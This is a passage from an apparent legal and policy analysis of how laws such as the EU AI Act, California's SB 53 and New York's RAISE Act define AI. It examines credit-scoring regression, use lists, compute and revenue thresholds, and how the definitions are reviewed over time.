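| Autonomy | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Objectives | Yes: to tell good risks from bad | Yes: to fit past repayments | Yes: to fit past repayments |
| Inference | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Outputs | Yes: a prediction | Yes: a prediction | Yes: a prediction |
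| Influence | Yes: it affects who gets a loan | Yes | Yes |

The entries in the first and last columns are fairly certain. The hand-written points are rules that people alone defined, which recital 12 excludes. The only doubt is whether such a set of rules would become an expert system if it were elaborate enough. The autonomy entry is "probably" because a person has fixed how many points each answer earns, and on the stricter interpretation of autonomy that would be a second reason to exclude the table of points.

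The neural network learns from data, and the Commission names deep learning among its examples of AI. The trained network alone would only be an AI model, though. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act treats models as components that need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. The lender's finished scoring software would have such components.

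#### The dispute over logistic regression

The guidelines mention logistic regression once, in paragraph 42. That paragraph excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and it gives linear and logistic regression as examples. A lender could take this to mean that regression models are not AI.

ICCL thinks this misreads the paragraph. It argues that regression is excluded only when it helps make another calculation more efficient. It cites paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its "decision making models". On ICCL's reading, regression that helps decide who gets public benefits or credit adjusts those models, so it remains covered.

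Poretschkin and Naeven think both interpretations are possible and find the paragraph confusing. Training a regression model is a kind of optimisation, because the computer looks for the weights that give the smallest error. But so is training almost any machine learning model, and regression generally doesn't involve speeding up an optimisation method. ICCL's interpretation fits the heading and the examples better, since the examples are about weather simulations and satellites. If "those models" are the regressions, this interpretation is harder to reconcile with the Commission's statement that "those models" don't go beyond basic data processing.

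Banks have arguments that don't depend on paragraph 42. AFME, a lobby group for large banks, argued in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that static logistic regression should not count as AI because such models are deterministic and easy to explain, don't adapt, use variables that people selected, and remain under full human control.

Most of these reasons have little to do with Article 3(1). The definition doesn't mention explainability, it makes adaptiveness optional, and a trained neural network can be deterministic too. Human control is relevant to autonomy, but the Commission requires very little autonomy. Only the fact that people select the variables is relevant to inference, and even then the weights come from data.

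I think the text of the Act slightly favours including regression, because recital 12 refers to approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives", which describes regression well. The drafting history is less helpful. The Council's recital named logistic regression as machine learning and the final Act doesn't, but the negotiators may have dropped the name because they rejected the idea or because they wanted a shorter recital. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but that doesn't settle the matter either. The European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (January 2024) explained that lenders mostly build credit scores with traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. If the Act excluded all of those, the entry on credit scoring would apply to rather few credit scores. But the list covers only "AI systems" for credit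 scoring, so a bank can answer that the entry was never meant to cover the others.

#### How much the data decide

Poretschkin and Naeven suggest grading systems by how much data shape them, instead of arguing about the names of techniques. Their scale covers only systems that learn from data, not logic- and knowledge-based ones.

| Level | What the data decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Points written by hand |
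| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression in which software selects the variables |
| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees |
| 4 | The features that the model works with | Neural networks |

If paragraph 42 excludes regression, the definition does not cover systems at level 1, does cover those at level 3 and above, and is uncertain for level 2. If fitting a formula to data counts as deriving a model, the definition covers every system from level 1 upwards.

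The researchers then built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression for the final step but differed in the earlier steps, where someone has to choose which facts to use and where to divide a quantity like income into bands.

For the first scorecard, software did both. To choose the bands it used a decision tree, which tries out possible cuts and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from the rest. The measure is entropy, which is highest when a group is an even mixture and zero when everyone in it is alike:

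H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group with each outcome. Suppose 100 out of 200 borrowers defaulted, so the entropy H is 1. A cut at a certain income gives two groups of 100, with 80 defaulters in the poorer group and 20 in the richer one. Each group has an entropy of about 0.72, so the cut reduces entropy by about 0.28, which is its gain. The software compares the gains from different cuts, makes the cut with the largest gain, and repeats the process within each group until it reaches limits that people have set.

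For the second scorecard, the researchers looked at tables of default rates and chose the bands themselves. They also selected the variables by hand, using a statistic that measures how well each one predicts default.

| | Software chose bands and variables | People chose bands and variables |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter | 85.2% | 85.0% |
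| Average precision | 0.374 | 0.360 |
| AI system if regression is out? | Yes | No |
| AI system if regression is in? | Yes | Yes |

(Average precision summarises a model's precision over all levels of recall, and is more informative when defaults are rare.)

The two scorecards rank borrowers about equally well, and both end up as a table of points. Yet on one interpretation of the guidelines, the Act would cover only the first. This is only one dataset, and another team might have chosen worse bands by hand, but it shows that whether a lender's scorecard counts as AI can depend on a separate step before the logistic regression. Poretschkin and Naeven assume that the step with the highest level determines the level of the whole system. This is sensible, although neither the Act nor the guidelines contain such a rule.

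This also makes enforcement harder, because an official who sees only the finished table can't tell whether it is an AI system without finding out how the lender made it. A lender that wants to avoid the Act could have its staff choose the bands and lose very little accuracy. An applicant turned down by either scorecard is in the same position, so a definition that separates the two is hard to justify by the Act's purpose of protecting people's rights. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe makes a similar argument for keeping regression within the high-risk rules. However, people who choose the bands themselves are more likely to notice one that makes no sense, and catching such errors is part of the purpose of the Act's duties.

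### Where the definition stands in late 2026

The EU could have settled the matter when it amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, had complained that the proposal left the definition of an AI system unchanged, and wanted the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression explicitly. According to *ECB*, a summary by the consultancy iason, the European Central Bank (2026) suggested instead, in its March opinion on the proposal, that regression models for credit scoring should generally not be considered high-risk, because they are transparent and banks have long experience with them. This would have spared the banks the heavier duties without deciding whether their models are AI.

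Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that legislators kept the 2024 wording of Article 3(1) but changed the definitions around it. They added two for smaller companies and clarified when a "safety component" fulfils a safety function. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had struggled with the term "safety component".

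The Commission's interpretation hasn't changed much either. When it published the guidelines, it promised in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) to update them in the light of experience. But the version it adopted in July 2025 still contains the passages that ICCL had criticised that February, under the same paragraph numbers. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, refer readers to that version for the meaning of "AI system", and there is no sign that the Commission has replaced it since.

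The new drafts also leave the dispute about credit scores unresolved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of an AI system that turns a person's income and payment behaviour into a number to support a lending decision, and classify it as high-risk. The example describes "an AI system" without naming a technique, so a lender with a regression model can't tell from it whether the model is AI, only that it would be high-risk if it were. AFME also notes that the drafts treat a grade calculator, which works out a weighted average, as an AI system that qualifies for an exemption. AFME objects that calculating a weighted average involves no inference, so the calculator shouldn't need an exemption.

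The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for credit scoring and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Scoring systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The uncertainty therefore most affects lenders who plan to build a new scorecard or significantly redesign an old one.

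## How laws narrow or replace the term AI

Legislatures can make the vagueness of "AI" matter less by adding a condition about what the system is for, how much it influences a decision, how much computation went into it, or how much money its developer makes. For example, a lender with a regression scorecard has to worry about the meaning of "infers" because credit scoring is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A shop that forecasts umbrella sales with the same statistical method has much less to worry about, since sales forecasting isn't on the list and the Act would require almost nothing of the shop whether or not its system counted as AI. Some laws drop the term AI altogether.

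### Lists of uses

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that has to pass an outside check under existing EU product law. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. The annex's entry on credit covers AI systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect fraud.

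The list adds to the definition and doesn't replace it. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission confirms that a system must meet the definition in Article 3(1) before it can be high-risk.

Uses are usually easier to recognise than inference. A bank, for example, knows whether it is scoring borrowers. But the Act goes by a system's "intended purpose", which means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Changing those descriptions can therefore change what the Act covers, even if the software stays the same. The test is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which can screen CVs even if its provider never mentions hiring. According to the draft guidelines, a system presented as suitable for almost anything will count as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service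 isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A customer who gives an ordinary AI system a new, high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties.

The terms that describe uses can also be vague. In the recitals to its 2026 amendments, the European Union concedes that the old definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. Under the amendments, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Convenience, user assistance and better performance don't count as safety functions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the narrower scope applies from 2 August 2028.

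### What a list of uses does to the count

Whether a list of uses reduces disagreement depends on which products people disagree about. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 software products, a narrow reading of "AI system" covers 30, and a wide reading covers those 30 and another 140. The law also has a list of high-risk uses, and 10 of the undisputed 30 products are for uses on that list.

If the 140 disputed products are mostly sales dashboards and stock forecasts, perhaps only 4 have a high-risk use. If they include many simple scoring tools for lenders, employers and schools, the number might be 70.

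| | Narrow reading | Wide reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI systems | 30 | 170 | 5.7-fold |
| High-risk, if the disputed products are mostly office software | 10 | 14 | 1.4-fold |
| High-risk, if they include many scoring tools | 10 | 80 | 8-fold |

The same list of uses nearly closes the gap in one market and widens it in the other. The general relationship is:

new gap = old gap × (high-risk share of the wide set / high-risk share of the narrow set)

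The list narrows the gap only if the disputed products are less likely than the undisputed ones to have a listed use. A third of the narrow set is high-risk, so the break-even point is a third of the 140 disputed products, or about 47. If the disputed products are mostly office software, 14 of the 170 products in the wide set (8 percent) are high-risk, and the gap shrinks to about a quarter of its size. If they include many scoring tools, 80 of the 170 (47 percent) are high-risk, and the gap grows by about 40 percent.

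Even in the market with many scoring tools, the list cuts the number of disputed products that could face the heavier duties from 140 to 70. But those 70 are most of the 80 products the law might regulate, and their makers would lose the most by guessing wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured which kind of market is more common. Credit scoring resembles the market with many scoring tools, because logistic regression, the technique in dispute, is a common way to build a credit score. Marketing is closer to the other kind, since appliedAI put 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems it classified in the low-risk class.

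The example also assumes that everybody agrees which uses are high-risk, but appliedAI couldn't tell whether 40 percent of its systems were. If 4 of the 10 undisputed AI products were similarly unclear, the lowest count would be 6 instead of 10. In the market with mostly office software, the highest count would then be 2.3 times the lowest.

### A system's role in a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, regulates automated decisions without using the term AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Schuett quotes European data protection authorities, who define automated decision-making as the ability to decide "by technological means without human involvement" and count effects on a person's finances or access to health care, work or education as potentially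 significant.

The hand-written scorecard, the logistic regression and the neural network are treated the same under this test, because a computer that adds up hand-written points processes data as automatically as a neural network does. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The Court didn't have to decide whether the score was AI.

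Under such laws, it is hard to judge how much the human contributes. For example, software might rank 200 job applicants, and a recruiter might then read the top ten applications and pick one.

| Rule | Role the software must have | Does the rule cover the ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests "solely" on it | Arguable: a person chose the winner, but nobody read the other 190 applications |
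| US federal rules on high-impact AI | It is a "principal basis" for the decision | Arguable |
| EU AI Act, exemption in Article 6(3) | It materially influences the outcome | Yes, if the tool is an AI system |

The AI Act uses the role test to exempt some systems from its list of high-risk uses, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption is narrow. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in its commentary on the draft guidelines that a system isn't preparatory if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation. A system that profiles people always stays high-risk, and credit scoring is a standard example of profiling.

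A company can try to escape a role test by adding an employee who approves whatever the software suggests. An authority can check how often the employee overrules the software. If that happens only twice in a thousand decisions, the human role is probably nominal. This is easier to check than whether software "infers", but it depends on the company keeping records. The answer may also change when a new manager arrives.

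### The OECD's wording in three laws

The EU, California and New York all use versions of the OECD's sentence about systems that infer how to generate outputs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most powerful AI models. The table uses the Californian text from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the 2026 New York text from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

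| | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Term | AI system | Artificial intelligence model |
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | "engineered or machine-based system" |
| Inference | It "infers" how to generate outputs | It "can" infer how to generate outputs |
| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | None |
| Further condition for the heaviest duties | Mainly a high-risk use | Training compute, and the developer's revenue |

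The two American laws define an AI model in identical words. As written, their definition is a little wider than the EU's because it includes the word "engineered", which Weitzel blamed for making definitions of AI cover sundials. Their definition applies to models, which the EU treats as components of systems, so a company can't simply reuse its European analysis in California.

These differences have almost no practical effect, because the American definition is only the first part of a longer one. SB 53 regulates a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Fitting a credit scorecard to 150,000 borrowers takes well under a trillion operations, which is at least fourteen powers of ten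 below the threshold. California therefore doesn't have to decide whether logistic regression infers, but a bank's duties under the EU's version of the same sentence may depend on the answer.

### Compute and revenue thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model, engineers often use this approximation:

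C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of word fragments it learns from. Training a model with a trillion values on 17 trillion fragments takes about 10²⁶ operations, which a developer can calculate before training begins.

Under its AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the model's provider then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities are equivalent. The Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

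California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

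New York originally used compute to decide which developers were large, but it has replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's law, SB 53, is already in force, and New York will start to enforce its own in January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois among the states with a similar framework, but lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces in implementing SB 53. Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal to do so.

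We can test compute thresholds on the same market of 1,000 products. If 3 of them are language models above the threshold, the narrow and wide readings of "AI" both give 3 regulated products, because nobody doubts that these models are AI. But the threshold also excludes every hiring, credit and exam tool in the market. It might suit a law about catastrophic risks from very capable models, but it would not help someone who was refused a loan because of a scorecard.

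The number of models a law covers can also vary if people disagree about which computation to count. Suppose a strict counting rule puts three models above the threshold and a generous one puts six. As with the list of uses, the effect of adding a revenue test depends on which cases are disputed. The test removes the difference if the three extra models come from small companies, but leaves it unchanged if they come from large ones.

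### Counting the computation

People are likely to disagree about what to count, because training a model now involves much more than one long run. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes several kinds of computation that a simple total can miss. DeepMind's parent company has an interest in how such laws work, but the paper's technical points don't depend on that.

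Here is an invented model that a Californian developer builds in five steps. The threshold in these units is 10.

| Step | Operations, in units of 10²⁵ | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: learning to predict text | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 9 |
| Using another model to write training text | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Training models that grade its answers | 0.5 | 11 |
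| Training a larger "teacher" model for it to imitate | 20 | 31 |

SB 53 expressly includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These add up to 9, which is too little for this to be a frontier model. Adding the synthetic text puts it over the threshold, but the statute's definition doesn't mention synthetic text. Epoch AI notes that the EU counts synthetic data, whereas a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. The share in the table is plausible, since generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget of Microsoft's phi-4, although Epoch AI calls that an extreme case.

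The teacher model makes the largest difference. In distillation, a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, the teacher, and can keep most of its abilities with far less computation. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. In the table, the teacher is above the threshold, so its developer would already be a frontier developer, but the smaller model would still not need its own transparency report. If another company had trained the teacher, the developer of the smaller model might have no duties at all.

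An earlier version of the RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate, also treated as a frontier model any model that a developer had distilled from one with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The 2026 amendment dropped the distillation clause and the cost test from the definition. This made the New York law match California's, but it also removed a protection against distillation, a known way around the threshold.

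Authorities would also struggle to check a developer's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical mechanism that could confirm a reported figure or reveal an undisclosed training run. A developer could distil or fine-tune an existing model, or split the training so that no single report shows the whole. An authority with access to the company's records could still audit the total, but an outsider couldn't verify it.

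SB 53 sets sensible criteria for judging such thresholds. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold gives developers good advance notice, and SB 53 helps by covering those who have started training and intend to cross it. But the threshold is less simple to apply and hard for outsiders to verify. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies with audited accounts, but it measures a company's size rather than the danger of its model. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require further laws.

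### A weakening proxy for capability

Even an exact measure of training compute would be only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and pointed out that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability.

Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through problems at length, has weakened the connection further. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had this training and more time to think. On a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1-high scored 77 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation used in pre-training. The comparison is approximate, because OpenAI hasn't published the figures and it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o.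 Still, a simple sum counts an operation in reasoning training the same as any other, although it seems to add far more capability.

Developers can also use computation after training, when the model answers a question. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. That would put the model below even the EU's threshold, which counts only training computation. The hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and the true figure probably varies a lot between tasks. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, similarly argues that models below the threshold can match frontier capability with enough computation at the time of use. Tools such as web search and coding software also make a model more capable without adding to its training computation.

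The Carnegie Endowment gave an example of what a threshold can miss. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were not among them. Yet tests by a US government centre indicated that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than similar American ones. This is a fair example of under-inclusion if the law is meant to prevent misuse, though ease of hijacking matters less in a model that can't do much harm.

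A fixed computation threshold can also come to cover too many models. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in pre-training grows four to five times a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, and tenfold is the difference between the European and American thresholds. A threshold that covers only a handful of models when a legislature chooses it may soon cover many, including some no longer near the frontier. More efficient models with dangerous capabilities can also stay below it. The law can therefore cover both too much and too little for its purpose, even if its wording and interpretation stay the same.

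Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Developers allocate most of the computation before training, auditors can examine it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. New frontier capabilities will probably continue to appear first in the models that use the most computation. These are good reasons to use a threshold to choose which models to examine, but they don't justify treating a model just below the threshold as safe.

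### Schuett's alternative

Schuett would leave the term "AI" out of scope clauses entirely instead of adding conditions to it. He thinks a legislature should start from the risk it wants to reduce and then name what causes that risk: the technique behind a system, its use, or its capabilities. A law on biased policing, for example, might cover facial recognition for law enforcement if the system uses supervised learning. Schuett judged all three kinds of definition by the same six requirements he had applied to definitions of AI.

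| Requirement | AI | Technique | Use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Exact wording | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandability | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicability | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexibility | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

None of them meets every requirement, so Schuett recommends combining them. This makes a law less over-inclusive, because a system has to meet several conditions before the law applies. But it can't fix under-inclusion, because each extra condition excludes more systems. In the example, a police force could escape the law by buying software that uses another technique.

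Schuett's proposal works well for the credit scores that are hard to classify under the AI Act. It uses a standard textbook definition of supervised learning as learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs. Logistic regression easily fits this definition because the inputs are facts about past borrowers and the labels show who defaulted. A law on "credit scoring based on supervised learning" would cover both of Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecards and exclude the points that a manager wrote by hand. A lender wouldn't need to interpret "infers" or paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines.

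Other techniques are harder to classify than Schuett suggests by answering "yes" for exact wording. A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that nobody has labelled. Lawyers could argue about whether the next word counts as a label, which would make this supervised learning, and the developer may then also use reinforcement learning. Schuett also assumes that a recruiting tool with a simple statistical method is less risky than one with supervised learning. Logistic regression is both a simple statistical method and a form of supervised learning, so naming the technique wouldn't separate the two tools.

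Capabilities can be just as hard to define. For future systems as capable as people across most tasks, Schuett suggests regulating "recursive self-improvement", which he defines as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Depending on what counts as an agent, this could include a spam filter that retrains itself every night. Singer and colleagues use the same term much more narrowly, for AI that fully automates AI research. Physical interaction is clearer, but Schuett admits that it describes vending machines as well as industrial robots.

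Uses seem the most promising of the three. Schuett cites an engineering standard's six levels of driving automation, which American and European authorities have adopted. An official can apply those levels without deciding whether a car is intelligent.

### Reasons to keep a general definition

Schuett called the term AI in the Commission's 2021 proposal an "empty shell" because the annexes listing techniques and uses determined what the proposal covered. He thought this was close to his own approach. The final Act kept the list of uses but removed the annex of techniques, so cases that annex would have settled now depend on the general definition.

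Some legal scholars nevertheless want a single definition of AI, and there are practical reasons for one. The Act has rules that apply across many uses, such as the requirement that companies support their staff's understanding of AI. Repeating these rules in a separate law for every use would be tedious. A general term also makes it easier to respond to new uses. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, which the 2024 list of prohibited practices had not mentioned. Because the Act already defined AI systems and the duties of those who sell and use them, legislators could add the ban to an existing framework.

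Separate definitions can also conflict. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had to deal with two meanings of "safety component", one in the AI Act and one in machinery law. A dozen laws, each covering a different use, could create many more such problems for a company whose product has several purposes.

A legislature could keep the general definition for these shared rules without using it to decide every hard case. The entry on credit scoring, for instance, could cover software that scores a person's creditworthiness by any technique, including hand-written points. Lenders might reasonably object that rules about the quality of training data make no sense for a score that has none. The law would have to apply those rules only to scores derived from training data, but it could require lenders to explain and review a refusal based on any score.

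## How a definition is kept current after enactment

What a definition covers can change after a law passes, even if nobody touches the text. Developers release new kinds of software, officials publish guidance, and judges decide disputes. Legislators can also rewrite the text, or let somebody else rewrite parts of it. For the EU AI Act, the routes compare like this:

| Route | What changes | Who acts | How fast | Binding? | Notice for companies |
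|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology under old words | Coverage | Developers | At once | Yes, the Act already applies | None |
| Guidelines | Reading | European Commission | Months | No | Little |
| Court ruling | Reading | EU Court of Justice | Usually years | Yes | None, because a ruling normally applies to the past too |
| Delegated act | Wording of certain parts | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Months of preparation, then usually three to six more | Yes | Usually at least three months |
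| Scheduled review | Nothing directly | Commission | Every one to four years | No | Early warning of possible changes |
| Amendment | Any wording | Parliament and Council | Under eight months for the 2026 changes, over three years for the original Act | Yes | Whatever dates legislators set |

An existing definition can cover new technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks like booking travel with little supervision. The 2024 text of the Act doesn't mention agents, but an agent built on a language model clearly infers how to generate outputs, so it meets the definition without any further decision.

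Guidelines are quicker than legislation because the Commission can issue and revise them without a vote in Parliament. They aren't binding, but they can affect fines. When the European Union amended the Act's article on penalties in 2026, it kept a rule that national governments must take the Commission's guidelines into account. A company that followed them would have a good argument for leniency, though a court could still decide that the guidelines were wrong.

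The Court of Justice can settle what the definition means, but only after a dispute reaches it, usually because a national court has asked for an interpretation. If nobody sues over a borderline system, its status can remain unsettled indefinitely.

### What the Commission can change by itself

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have let the Commission change what counted as AI by updating the annexed list of AI techniques through a delegated act, which changes specified parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Negotiators dropped the annex and didn't add a similar power in its place. The European Commission's official text of *Article 97* lists the delegated powers in the Act as amended, and none of them covers the definition in Article 3(1).

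The Commission can still change several provisions that narrow the Act's scope. The review dates below come from the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Part of the AI Act | Who can change it | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, Article 3(1) | Parliament and Council | None of its own; general evaluation of the Act by August 2029 |
| Prohibited practices, Article 5 | Parliament and Council | Yearly |
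| High-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III | Commission | Yearly |
| The eight areas themselves | Parliament and Council | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Exemptions from the high-risk list, Article 6(3) | Commission | None of their own |
| Threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Article 51 | Commission | None of its own |

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from each member state. It then sends the act to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Most of these powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

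The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission may add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. The Commission can't add a use just because it is new or worries the public. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't reduce people's overall protection.

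In July 2026 legislators added Annex XIV, which resembles the old list of techniques. It sorts AI systems into symbolic AI, machine learning, generative AI and "emerging AI technologies", which include agents. The Commission can update the list by delegated act as technology changes. However, the annex only records which kinds of AI system an inspection body is qualified to assess. Its code for machine learning systems "that process structured data" would suit a credit scorecard based on regression, but only if the scorecard already qualifies as an AI system.

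### The first yearly review

The Commission published its first yearly review of the high-risk list and the prohibitions in May 2026. It had consulted national governments, received 547 responses from companies, researchers and others, and examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. Almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or covered well enough by other EU laws. About 30 percent seemed relevant enough to examine in detail.

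The Commission proposed no changes to the high-risk list but marked several uses for monitoring, including debt collection, tenant screening and chatbots that offer emotional support. Most of these chatbots don't fit any use on the list. If they also fall outside all eight areas, the Commission can't add them itself, however strong the evidence becomes.

The review found one gap in the prohibitions, which didn't cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Seven weeks later, Parliament and the Council adopted amendments banning such systems. The review probably wasn't the only cause, since the amendments were already under negotiation when it came out.

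This first review had little evidence. The rules on high-risk systems didn't yet apply, and many governments said it was too early to change them. The incident data was also nearly a year old at publication, because the Commission had stopped collecting it at the end of May 2025. Most incidents came from media reports about AI, which are unlikely to mention a faulty system that nobody thinks of as AI. The review is therefore better at finding new harms from recognised AI than at finding mistakes in the definition.

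### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 also requires a yearly review. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must align them with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The review doesn't cover the underlying definition of an AI model. California and the EU therefore both provide for regular reviews of the conditions that narrow their laws, but neither provides for a specific review of the definition of AI.

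The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the review still makes the definitions adaptable, but the legislature must adopt any change.

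This gives developers more notice but takes longer. Most Californian statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation from January 2027 would normally bind nobody before January 2028. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will need repeated updates, because the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability after t months would be:

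C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/16)

Here C₀ is the computation needed at the start. After a year, a developer would need only about 59 percent of it, and after four and a half years about 10 percent. The real rate is uncertain and differs between tasks, but a process that takes a year could keep up with a decline this fast if the legislature acted on most of the recommendations. The department would also have to recommend lower thresholds, which affected companies would probably oppose.

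### Nanomaterials and the 50 percent rule

The EU has already tried to write a lasting definition of a new technology. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) gave a definition for use across EU laws. A material is a nanomaterial if at least 50 percent of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)

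Both numbers were partly conventions, although they look far more exact than "infers". The Commission's scientific advisers found no scientific evidence for the upper limit of 100 nanometres. The advisers had also proposed a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15 percent instead of 50 percent, but the Commission rejected it because it would have covered too many materials.

The answer also depends on how a laboratory measures the particles. Suppose a powder has 100 round particles of equal density, 60 of them 50 nanometres across and 40 that are 250 nanometres across. Each large particle weighs as much as 125 small ones. The small particles may stick together in clusters of 20, each more than 100 nanometres across.

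| What the laboratory measures | Nanoscale share | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individual particles | 60 of 100, or 60% | Yes |
| Mass | About 1% | No |
| Number of separate objects, counting each cluster as one | 0 of 43, or 0% | No |

The definition requires the first measurement, which some instruments cannot make. The European Commission warned in 2011 that different methods might not give comparable results. Its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) still called this the main problem with borderline materials, because different methods or samples could lead to opposite conclusions.

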